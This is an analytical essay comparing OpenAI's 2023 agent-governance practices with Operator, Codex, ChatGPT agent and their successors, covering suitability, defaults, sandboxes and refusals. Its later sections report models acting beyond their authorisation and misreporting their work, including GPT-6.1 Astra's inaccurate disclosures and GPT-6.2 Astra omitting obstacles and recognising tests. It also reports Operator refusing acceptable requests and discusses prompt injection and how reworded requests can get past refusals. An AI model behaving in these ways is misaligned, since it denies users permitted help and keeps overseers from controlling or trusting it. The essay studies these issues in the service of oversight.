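# OpenAI's 2023 practices for governing AI agents compared with Operator, Codex and ChatGPT agent

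## What did OpenAI propose in 2023, and which products are compared with it?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most agents today connect a language model, which produces text, to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that the text can trigger a click, a payment or a change to a file. People can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that acts on a wrong answer may spend money before anyone notices the mistake.

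*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* is a white paper that suggests ways to keep AI agents safe and accountable. Its lead authors were Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage. OpenAI published it in December 2023 and opened a small grant programme to go with it. In January 2025 the company released Operator, which it described as one of its first agents, and Codex and ChatGPT agent followed within six months.

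### Who answers for an agent

Shavit and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. They call this degree agenticness, which they define as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". It has four components.

Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that answers questions about programming and law has more of it than one that only sorts the questions by subject. Environmental complexity grows with the number of domains, tools and interested parties, and with the length of the task. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, which human customer-service staff can do and rule-based phone systems mostly can't. Independent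 execution is how reliably the system reaches its goal without a person stepping in. The paper's example is a car that can drive itself under certain conditions.

This definition draws no clear line between an agent and a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Agenticness also does not imply consciousness or a human-like manner. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), published by other researchers a month after the white paper, cites it and two earlier works in defining an agent. OpenAI's product announcements define agents more simply. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes them as "AIs capable of doing work for you independently", which keeps only the independent execution from the 2023 definition.

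In the white paper, three parties share responsibility for an agent. The model developer trains the model and so broadly sets what it can do. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, which includes writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and designing the interface. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. One company can hold several of these roles. If a firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's API, OpenAI is the developer, OpenAI and the firm are both deployers, and the firm's customer is the user.

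OpenAI both trained the model and runs the product for Operator, Codex and ChatGPT agent, so it cannot shift blame between developer and deployer. Company accounts also involve a workspace administrator, a party the three-way scheme does not name. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, administrators of Enterprise workspaces could switch the agent on (it was off by default), decide which staff and which apps could use it, and ask OpenAI to block particular websites.

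The white paper's central example shows why it matters to distinguish the parties. A user who does not live in Japan tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer could have stopped it from acting without explicit approval. The user could have declined to give purchasing power to software with known faults, and even the airline could have required a human to consent to the sale. Each can therefore blame the others, and the party held responsible may be one that had no reasonable way to prevent the loss.

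Shavit and colleagues want society to agree beforehand on a baseline of best practices for each party, so that after a harm one can ask who fell short of it. Suppose the baseline required deployers to get the user's approval for every large purchase. A deployer that bought the ticket without asking would have fallen short, but if the user had approved it without checking, attention would shift to the user. Shavit and colleagues hope the baseline could inform regulation, contracts, insurance and how courts think about each party's duty of care, though they do not present it as a legal standard in itself.

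*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* holds that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, because otherwise no one has a reason to prevent it. A baseline may not achieve this, since it identifies only a party that deviated from it. If every party follows the baseline and the agent still causes a loss, no one has deviated, yet someone is supposed to answer for the loss. The paper mentions more radical schemes, such as legal personhood for agents combined with compulsory insurance, but it does not choose among them and offers no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability.

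### The seven practices and their limits

What the white paper does offer is a list of seven practices, which its authors intend as overlapping layers of defence:

1. Suitability: the deployer or the user checks beforehand whether the agent can do the intended task reliably in the conditions it will meet.
2. Limits and approval: the deployer, or sometimes the developer or the user, rules some actions out altogether and makes others, such as a large irreversible payment, wait for the user's explicit consent.
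3. Defaults: the developer shapes the model to fill gaps in its instructions with common-sense assumptions, for instance that users would rather keep their money, and to ask when the user's goal is unclear.
4. Legibility: the deployer lets the user see what the agent did and the reasoning that led to it.
5. Monitoring: the deployer or the user sets up a second AI system that automatically reviews the agent's reasoning and actions.
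6. Attributability: a reliable means of identification, perhaps a unique identifier for each running agent, makes it possible to trace harm back to an accountable person.
7. Interruptibility: the deployer makes sure that the user can halt the agent at any time, with a fallback for whatever it leaves half done.

The paper words most of these practices more tentatively than a summary suggests, with a "could" or a "may". Shavit and colleagues call them building blocks for a discussion. Under the seven headings they list thirty-five open questions, eight of them on interruptibility. Some are about whether a practice can work at all, such as how to tell if a human's approval of an action means anything, or how to test a sandbox (an enforced boundary around what the agent can reach) without risking that the agent breaks out of it. OpenAI does not commit to following the practices anywhere in the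 paper, so an OpenAI product that departs from one of them breaks no promise. The departure is still worth knowing about, because the paper describes what prudent developers and deployers should do once a baseline exists, and few companies were better placed than OpenAI to try it out.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* calls its practices insufficient for fully dealing with the risks of the AI systems of 2023, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones. It does not cover how to train a capable model that follows its user's goals, saying the methods were changing too fast for any consensus. It also does not say how two companies that share a role should split the duties. It discusses the wider effects of agents, such as job losses, rushed adoption by competing firms and many similar systems failing at once, but says these will probably need further measures.

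The most consequential omission from the seven practices is security against attackers who try to hijack an agent. The 2023 paper predicted that hijacking would be a significant challenge and would call for practices of its own, which proved correct. By 2025 OpenAI was treating prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the agent reads, as one of the main risks of its agents. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says OpenAI placed particular emphasis on defending against it.

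Some safeguards that resemble the white paper's practices also serve a purpose outside it, which complicates any comparison with the 2023 list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the pause in which a user confirms an action as a defence against both the agent's own mistakes and prompt injection. This pause resembles the white paper's practice of requiring approval, but that does not show that OpenAI was working from the white paper.

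### The three products

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. It worked in its own remote browser. Its model, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced the same day, received screenshots of web pages and responded by clicking, scrolling and typing. Operator therefore needed no special connection to a shop or booking service, and it could in principle use most sites that a person can use with a mouse and keyboard. If the user logged in to an email account or a shop, Operator could act there too.

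Codex, which OpenAI released in the cloud on 16 May 2025, had a much narrower reach. According to an addendum to the report on the underlying models (OpenAI, 2025), each agent ran in its own container, a closed-off computing environment that held a copy of the user's code. Internet access ended once setup was complete, so the agent could not, for example, buy a plane ticket. It could read and edit files in the container and run commands, including tests, and the user could inspect the result before exporting it. But Codex also works outside OpenAI's cloud. The *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 mention "local and SSH threads", which run on the user's own computer or on another machine reached over a network, where the agent can more easily damage things the user would mind losing.

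OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 for the Pro, Plus and Team plans, and added Enterprise and Edu plans on 8 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* release notes (2025). It combined Operator's browser with deep research, an earlier ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a report. The agent had a virtual computer with a visual browser, a faster text-only browser and a terminal for typed commands with limited network access. It could read from the user's other services, such as Gmail or GitHub, through connectors, but to act on those services it needed the user to log in through the browser.

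In the white paper's terms, this was a jump in environmental complexity, and OpenAI acknowledged that the wider set of tools and larger audience gave the product a higher overall risk profile than Operator's. A sample request in the launch post was to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four", nearly the same task as in the white paper's cheesecake example from nineteen months earlier.

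Much of what the public knows about these agents comes from system cards, OpenAI's published reports on the tests and safeguards of a model or product. The *Operator System Card* (2025), a typical example, covers the findings of red teamers, whom OpenAI engages to try to get around the safeguards. It also covers ratings under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scheme for grading whether a model could contribute to severe harm, and the protections OpenAI added as a result. OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by which party might be at fault: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or a hostile website. The white paper had made much the same distinction in a footnote, calling the three categories abuse, failure and vulnerability.

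System cards are useful evidence, but OpenAI chooses the tests, grades most of them and decides what to publish. It acknowledges some of the weaknesses. In the Operator card, it warns that a perfect test score does not guarantee the same performance in real use, and that the outside red teamers, who were advised to avoid causing real harm, may not have found the worst cases. It withheld details of attacks from the ChatGPT agent card to avoid helping attackers. A card also describes a product as it stood at release, and OpenAI wrote that it might revisit three of ChatGPT agent's safeguards: required supervision on sensitive sites, restrictions on the terminal's network access, and switching off ChatGPT's memory while the agent worked.

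### What has become of them

By late October 2026 only Codex survived under its own name. OpenAI absorbed Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and the separate Operator website is no longer accessible. ChatGPT agent lasted about a year. Its launch post now carries a notice that the post is outdated, and OpenAI states on the help page that the agent "is no longer available". (Further down, the same page still lists the plans on which agent mode is "currently available", so the older text there is best read as a record of how the product used to work.)

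The replacement is ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*. It can work on a project for hours, using the user's apps and files, and in the desktop app it can operate the user's own computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it opens websites in a remote browser that pauses when it needs information or confirmation.

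Users reported problems with the handover. In July 2026, subscribers complained in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, that agent mode had vanished without explanation. Some added that Work did not let them take over the browser to log in to a site, which Operator had allowed since its launch. This is consistent with OpenAI's release notes, which list 25 August as the date Work's browser gained the ability to complete tasks on signed-in websites, but only on the Plus and Pro plans.

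Codex began as a coding agent in a container without internet access, but its use has spread well beyond programming. It powers the shared team agents that OpenAI presented in April in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). Codex technology is also built into ChatGPT Work, which reads email and fills in web forms. On the day Work launched, the Codex app began merging into the ChatGPT desktop app, where Codex remains a separate view for developers. OpenAI said Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over 1 million of whom used it for work other than software.

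On 29 September 2026 OpenAI also began to roll out "dots", always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and continue working between conversations. They have more of what the white paper calls independent execution than anything the company sold in 2025. The comparison therefore considers both how each practice fared in 2025 and whether the successor products kept, loosened or dropped the safeguards.

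### Four ways to treat a practice

OpenAI may build a practice into a product, offer it as an option, leave it to users and give them advice, or omit it. A built-in practice operates whatever the user prefers. For example, the first cloud version of Codex had no internet connection. Approval is an option in ChatGPT Work, where OpenAI tells users that they decide when the agent needs it. An example of advice is the help page for ChatGPT agent, which recommended enabling only the apps that a task requires and avoiding open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything".

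Absence is the hardest of these to establish from outside. OpenAI says its published list of protections against prompt injection is incomplete, and its public descriptions of other safeguards may be too. "Absent" therefore means only that OpenAI has not publicly described anything that serves the practice's purpose.

Leaving a practice to the user is sometimes acceptable. Shavit and colleagues assign the suitability check to the deployer or the user, and they allow users to set up their own monitoring. They are stricter about interruption. The deployer should make sure that a user can always shut the agent down, so advice on a help page would not make up for a missing stop button.

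## What were the agents judged fit to do, and how do they act when instructions leave gaps?

The first practice on the 2023 list is to check, before an agent starts work, that it suits the task. Shavit and colleagues accept unreliable agents for low-stakes tasks if the interface gives users the right expectations. They are cautious about how well anyone can judge an agent's suitability, and describe agent testing as a young field with "more questions than answers".

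### Small error rates and long tasks

Testing is hard partly because an agent usually has to get many actions right in a row. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of success is 0.99^20, or about 82%, assuming that errors are independent and a single error spoils the task. Over 100 steps, its chance of success falls to about 37%. To finish 95% of the 20-step tasks, it would have to get each step right about 99.74% of the time, making roughly a quarter as many errors per step.

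Shavit and colleagues make this argument without figures, and treating errors as independent is a simplification. If an agent always fails on one kind of web page and nowhere else, its errors are concentrated in a few tasks, and more than 82% of tasks succeed. An agent also does better than calculated if it notices a mistake and goes back. But one mistake can lead to others. When OpenAI had Operator write code in ordinary text editors, small mistakes often made the whole task fail, or multiplied until the model ran out of time trying to fix them.

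One remedy in the white paper is to test each part of a job separately. A company building a GPT-4 agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service split the work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote a test for each. If a job has too many parts to test them all, Shavit and colleagues suggest starting with the riskiest actions, such as payments.

An agent that does well on tests of individual subtasks can still fail the whole task, though. In one test, OpenAI asked Operator to find a virus's genome in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. Operator reached the right page in all ten runs but never reported the letters correctly, because it misread or miscounted them on the screen.

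The white paper therefore settles for testing the agent end to end, in real or simulated conditions as close as possible to actual use. Such tests still miss rare situations that nobody thought to include, a problem that Shavit and colleagues say has significantly slowed the deployment of self-driving cars. While testing remains this immature, they advise deployers and users to rely more on other practices, such as human approval for high-stakes actions.

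### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI followed this advice fairly closely in its main test of Operator's mistakes. It wrote 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected users to bring, such as purchases and email management, and ran the model on them without safeguards. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which a user could reverse within a few minutes. The other 5 were harder to undo or potentially serious. In these, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

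A hundred tasks is a small sample, and OpenAI chose them by guessing what people would ask for. If each of the five serious errors fell on a different task, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 11%. If the true rate is 5%, someone who gave the model ten tasks a week without safeguards would each week have a 40% chance of at least one such error. Before release, OpenAI added confirmations, which it estimated cut the risk by about 90%.

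The 100-task test counted troublesome errors but did not measure how often Operator finished the job. The system card measures completion with a score on OSWorld, a benchmark of open-ended tasks on real computer systems. OpenAI reported the score in March 2025, when it offered Operator's model to selected developers through its API. The model scored 38.1%, and OpenAI concluded that it was "not yet highly reliable" for automating tasks on an operating system and recommended human oversight. The 62% failure rate on OSWorld is compatible with 13 troublesome errors in 100 everyday tasks, because an agent that gives up halfway scores badly but may do no harm.

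Results also depended on how OpenAI worded the request. In tests of whether Operator could acquire computing resources by itself, one subtask was to load a software package and launch a server. Operator never succeeded with the standard prompt, but it succeeded in 90% of runs when OpenAI wrote more detailed instructions to avoid its weaknesses. Shavit and colleagues had asked how a deployer could test the combination of agent and user. If wording alone can move a score from 0% to 90%, results from expertly written prompts may be a poor guide to what an ordinary user can expect.

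### Who decides whether a task is suitable

OpenAI called both Operator and the API version a "research preview". It first gave Operator to a limited group so that it could watch how people used the agent and strengthen the safeguards, which made the early users part of the test. In the system card it also described what the model was good for. It did best on short, repeatable tasks and had more trouble with complex ones and with environments such as slideshows and calendars. (The misdated medication reminder is the kind of mistake one would expect from that.)

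The "research preview" label warns users that the product is unfinished and leaves them to decide whether it suits a particular task. The white paper permits this, but users are badly placed to judge. Few will run a hundred trial tasks before giving the agent access to their inbox, and the label doesn't tell them that the model without safeguards made a serious error in about one in twenty tasks. The white paper also accepts unreliable agents only where the stakes are low, which is hardly true of a reminder to take medicine.

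Shavit and colleagues also ask at what point a user who uses an agent in an unintended way becomes responsible for the resulting harm. A general warning doesn't help much here, because it leaves the intended use undefined.

OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some high-stakes tasks, such as bank transactions, in effect judging it unfit for them. Developers who built on the API were better placed than ordinary users to judge the agent's fitness, because they knew which task their product would perform and could test it repeatedly. OpenAI advised them to run the agent in an isolated environment and to review its actions regularly.

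OpenAI's more recent advice is more specific about which model suits which work. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates desktop software, to paying users of ChatGPT Work and Codex in October 2026. OpenAI suggests Terra for high-volume jobs, such as copying figures from invoices into a company's accounts, and GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra for the most complex coding. Terra solved 50.3% of the problems on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on command-line work.

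OpenAI also tested Terra on prompts that tend to induce errors. At the low reasoning setting, where the model works only briefly on a problem, it erred on 16.7% of them, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. At the maximum setting, it erred on 4.3%. Whether Terra is fit for a task therefore depends partly on which setting the user or developer picks, and people with thousands of invoices to process will be tempted to choose the quicker one.

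These figures don't measure the error rate for ordinary invoices, because OpenAI used prompts that provoke mistakes. A business would have to measure that rate on its own invoices, as the white paper recommends. Even if only one entry in 200 were wrong, a bookkeeper might not find the errors for weeks.

### What the agents assume and when they ask

Even an agent that does well in tests will receive instructions with gaps. Shavit and colleagues point out that people don't want to tell their life story to get help baking a cake, so agents need common-sense defaults such as thrift. An agent should also lean towards the least disruptive way to reach a goal. Users should often be able to overrule these defaults by asking for something specific.

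When common sense can't fill a gap in the instructions, the white paper suggests training or prompting agents to recognise that they are unsure what the user wants and to ask, especially where the answer would change what they do. But too many questions make an agent tiresome to use, and some require the user to reveal private preferences. An agent that knows the user better can also pander to the user's apparent beliefs, as some AI systems do.

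Either habit would have prevented the Japanese cheesecake mishap. The agent would have looked for ingredients nearby if it had assumed its user wanted to save money, and it would have learned that the user had no plans to fly to Japan if it had asked.

Operator's defaults came partly from its system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gave the model. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy, and the programmer Simon Willison published extracts in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025). According to the extracts, OpenAI instructed the model to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, and not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

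This rule is a sensible compromise on how often to interrupt the user, since a full cart costs nothing until someone pays. But it applies at the end of a task, after the agent has decided what the user wants. An agent following it could have misunderstood the cheesecake request, searched for flights, picked one and filled in the passenger's name before asking anything. The user wouldn't have lost money but would have discovered the misunderstanding late. The extracts Willison quotes contain no instruction to ask about an unclear goal at the start, though the model may have learned to do so in training.

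The prompt also had conflicting rules for instructions on a web page or in an email. One rule required the model to ignore anything on the screen that looked like an instruction, even from the user, while another required it to confirm with the user before following instructions from emails or websites. If a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list in an email, the first rule would stop it and the second would let it proceed once the user confirmed.

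Developers using the API could also remove a default that exists only in a prompt by rewriting the prompt. The white paper assigns defaults mainly to the model developer, who can train them into the model. It leaves open how the model developer and the deployer should divide responsibility when the deployer builds a product the model developer didn't anticipate.

OpenAI used training for one of Codex's defaults. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations. The user may want to remove a few temporary files, while the agent runs a command that deletes days of unsaved work. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made while the agent was working. The agent might, for instance, undo a change it did not recognise.

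To correct this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits during practice tasks, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It then tested whether the model preserved the user's changes and avoided destructive actions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. If the score is the share of cases handled safely, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still failed in one case out of four. OpenAI presumably built the test around difficult cases, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower, but the card gives no estimate. A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) described the same training and test for GPT-5.2-Codex.

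This default matters because Codex's other protections usually don't cover a user's half-finished edits. When Codex runs on a user's own computer, its sandbox by default stops it from editing files outside the current project. But the half-finished edits are usually inside the project, where Codex has permission to write. Unless the user has saved a copy elsewhere, those edits are safe only if the model leaves them alone.

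Codex also had a cautious default. AI Agent Index's *Codex*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, describes the command-line version as read-only until the user marks a folder as trusted. Until then, the agent can inspect files and answer questions but needs approval for every edit or command. This default is literally the least disruptive option, but once the user trusts the folder, Codex can change files there without asking.

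OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, addresses a problem raised in the white paper, that agents may ask too often. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. For developers who want it to work alone for longer, OpenAI suggests a prompt that tells it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and carry on. The model should stop to ask only if the task's scope changes substantially, something blocks it or the user has to make a decision. It should also check before any irreversible or destructive action.

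This guidance is more precise than the 2023 advice. It has the agent decide whether to ask based on how easily a wrong guess could be reversed, and state its guesses so that the user can correct them. Developers can also give the model a tool for asking the user a question while it continues work that doesn't depend on the answer, which makes each question less of an interruption. But each app's developer decides whether to add the suggested prompt or the question tool.

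### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model acted beyond its instructions. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also faulted how the model reported its work to users. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

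Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra could continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to external tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before completing a task. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

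Shavit and colleagues asked how developers should balance conflicting default behaviours, and this is a hard case. Users want an agent that keeps trying after a failed login, but an agent that has learned to work around every obstacle may also try to work around a missing permission. Instructions rarely list the methods a user would object to, so the agent has to infer what it is allowed to do.

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra's fitness itself and withheld the model, which also differs from how it handled Operator's shortcomings. In January 2025 it released Operator, despite known faults, to a limited group of users with a warning label, and left much of the judgement about its fitness to them. The press accounts give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or what standard OpenAI had set.

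According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI still planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. It had used the same general method to teach Codex to leave users' edits alone.

The next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. It was meant to be OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Evidence is mixed on whether it fixed the faults of its shelved predecessor. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that measure agentic work. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra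 as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so GPT-6.2 Astra appears to have roughly returned to the standard of the last Astra model on sale.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was similar to this, although the two results may come from different tests and the fault may be milder in GPT-6.2 Astra. These omissions matter for suitability because a user who doesn't know about the obstacles can't judge whether to give the agent a similar task again.

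GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This is a good reason to take seriously Zvi's expectation that evaluations will become more misleading over time. The white paper's best method for judging fitness is to test an agent in conditions close to real use, which works only if the agent behaves the same way outside the test.

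## What are the agents prevented from doing?

An agent that can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently at other times, so it helps to have limits that hold whatever the agent decides. The second practice on the 2023 list covers such limits as well as approvals. Shavit and colleagues argue that agents should be barred entirely from some actions, such as controlling weapons, because an agent with known bounds is easier to operate safely. They also suggest that an agent could stop at intervals until a person has reviewed its work and authorised it to continue, so that it doesn't run unsupervised for longer than intended. Every such limit makes the agent less useful, and deployers have to weigh that loss against the reduction in risk.

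The paper describes limits that developers, deployers and users can each set. A model developer can train the model to refuse a task. A deployer can write a restriction into the software around the model, or have a monitoring system block an action. Users can set their own limits before the agent starts. Training doesn't ensure that the model will refuse, because developers can't yet guarantee to deployers and users how a model will behave.

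A restriction in the surrounding software can fail too. If a deployer forbids an action, the agent might email someone else and persuade them to take it, while hiding the consequences from the user. Shavit and colleagues propose strong network controls, which let an agent reach the outside world only through monitored channels. They say sandboxes could stop agents with hacking skills from escaping those controls, especially during development, when nobody is sure what a system can do. But they warn that current sandboxes "may not be well-suited to effectively bound highly-capable AI agents".

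### Refusals and blocked websites

Operator had to use ordinary websites, so OpenAI couldn't disconnect it from the internet. Instead, OpenAI sorted the tasks users might request, and the steps the model would take to complete them, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Operator could buy shoes if the user confirmed the order, because buying the wrong pair would do little harm. OpenAI considered trading shares too risky for the model to help with at all. It also had Operator refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, at least in what it called "this early stage".

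OpenAI supported these rules in several ways. Its usage policies prohibited users from automating investment decisions, it trained the model to refuse such requests, and the system blocked websites that could enable activities the policies prohibit. Blocking a site works even if the model fails to refuse, but it also prevents legitimate uses of that site. For example, a user may want the agent to look up a payment on a bank's website without moving any money, and only the model can distinguish that request from a request to make a transfer.

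OpenAI tested whether Operator refused artificially generated requests for banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. Its recall was 94%, meaning that it refused 94% of the requests it should have refused and let the other 6% through. OpenAI writes that it "fully" restricts the model from tasks such as trading shares. That accurately describes the policy, but the model follows the policy only most of the time. Results were similar for other forbidden tasks. OpenAI graded Operator's behaviour as safe in 97% of tests involving illicit activities, 97% of those involving purchases of regulated goods and all of those involving searches for sensitive personal data.

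This caution also led Operator to refuse acceptable requests. On the part of OpenAI's standard ChatGPT test that checks for such refusals, Operator avoided them 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious. That choice is defensible for an agent that can spend money, but users who often meet needless refusals will look for a less careful product.

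ChatGPT agent kept most of these prohibitions. OpenAI trained it not to gamble, buy regulated goods, transfer money between accounts or find personal data that people expect to stay private. It refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling and 98.5% of tasks that would have invaded someone's privacy. It also passed all ten manual tests in which a user asked it to use highly sensitive personal data to make decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit.

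ChatGPT agent did worse than Operator on high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. It refused 89% of them, while the original Operator, built on GPT-4o, refused 92%, and a later version built on o3 refused 98%. The system card doesn't explain the drop or say how many cases the test contained. If the test was small, the gap between 89% and 92% could be chance. The gap between 89% and 98% is harder to dismiss, because the share of requests not refused rose from 2% to 11% in a product with more tools and a larger audience.

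A user who wants the forbidden task done can also ask again. If each new wording had an independent 11% chance of success, six attempts would give the user about even odds of succeeding at least once. At 2%, it would take about 34 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who learns from each refusal may need fewer. A learned refusal is therefore better at stopping an honest user's rash request than at stopping a user determined to get round it.

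### ChatGPT agent's terminal and memory

Two of ChatGPT agent's limits at launch did not depend on the model's judgement. One applied to its terminal, where OpenAI restricted network traffic to GET requests, which fetch data, and only for images or certain datasets, such as commonly used official statistics. This made it hard for a terminal command to send a user's files to a stranger. However, the agent could still fill in forms on most websites through its visual browser, so data could leave that way.

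OpenAI also switched off memory, the ChatGPT feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, because it worried that instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent reveal what it remembered. In OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 78% of attempts to extract information already in the conversation through the visual browser, and 67% of attempts that required the agent to fetch the information first. These tests covered only the model, without OpenAI's other protections. Switching off memory made those weaknesses matter less, because the agent had no information from earlier conversations to leak, but users had to repeat their preferences in every task.

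### The Codex sandbox

Programming needs the internet less than shopping does, so OpenAI could have Codex work offline when it launched the agent in the cloud. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes a setup phase with network access, in which the container copies the user's code and installs the software it depends on, before the agent begins its offline work. According to *Agent approvals & security*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, passwords and other secrets that the user has configured are available during setup, but the system removes them before the agent starts work.

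Without an internet connection, Codex couldn't be used to attack a website, and a mistaken command couldn't wipe a remote database or flood a server with requests. Hidden instructions on web pages couldn't reach the model, and if instructions in the user's own code misled it, it couldn't send out the data it found. According to the addendum, attacks could still come in through the code itself or the software it depends on.

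OpenAI also trained Codex to refuse to write malicious software. The model refused 97% of such requests in a large synthetic test and 98% in a smaller set written by policy experts. This training was a second safeguard against attacks launched from the container, which had no internet connection. But the sandbox offered no protection if a user took a finished program out of the container and ran it elsewhere, so OpenAI had to rely on the refusals and on monitors that looked for suspicious requests.

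On a user's own computer, Codex has no separate container by default and runs in one of three modes. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation page defines them as follows.

| Mode | Files | Commands | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| read-only | Codex can look but not edit | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| workspace-write | Codex can edit the current project and temporary folders | Routine commands run freely inside the boundary | Off unless the user enables it |
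| danger-full-access | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits |

In the first two modes, Codex can ask to go beyond the sandbox's boundary, so the sandbox also determines when a person must approve an action. Codex recommends workspace-write for folders under version control, a system that keeps earlier versions of files. For other folders it recommends read-only, presumably because mistakes there are harder to undo. Even in workspace-write mode, the folders that hold the version history and Codex's own settings for the project stay read-only. An agent that damages the code therefore can't easily destroy the history the user needs to repair it, or loosen its own settings for next time.

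The documentation labels full access as "not recommended", and the command that switches off both the sandbox and the approvals is called "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", or "yolo" for short. OpenAI makes an exception when Codex's own sandbox can't run inside a container that a company has already built. It then advises the company to make the container the boundary and give Codex full access within it.

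### Enforced limits and learned limits

The operating system enforces the two restricted modes. On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, a security feature built into macOS. On Linux it uses bubblewrap and seccomp, and on Windows it uses either a native sandbox or the Linux one. Any program that Codex starts inherits the same restrictions. For example, if a project contains a test script that deletes the user's photo folder, the operating system blocks the deletion in workspace-write mode, even if the model overlooks the danger and runs the script. A model relying on its training would have to read the script and recognise the danger before running it.

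OpenAI tells users that with the sandbox they "aren't just trusting the agent's intentions". It also argues that enforced limits mean fewer interruptions, since the agent doesn't have to ask about each harmless command. Both points are fair, but an operating system handles files, programs and connections and has no information about what the user wants. It can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one in the same file, which is why OpenAI had to train Codex to leave users' half-finished work alone, or a grocery order from a bet if both go through the browser. Browser agents therefore depend on learned limits for much of what they must not do, while a coding agent can rely more on enforced ones.

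Enforced limits also depend on people setting them correctly. In the local version of Codex, a user who turns on network access, perhaps to install one missing package, gives Codex unrestricted access to the internet. To limit Codex to approved websites, the user must also turn on a proxy, which checks where each connection is going and is off by default. The proxy is carefully designed. It blocks every outside website the user hasn't approved, and a ban on a website always overrides permission for it.

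Codex has a separate setting for web search. By default, it searches a stored index that OpenAI maintains instead of loading live pages, which reduces the chance of encountering a page that an attacker has just prepared. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. If the user chooses full access, the default changes to live search, and Codex loses this protection as well as the sandbox.

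### Which limits OpenAI relaxed

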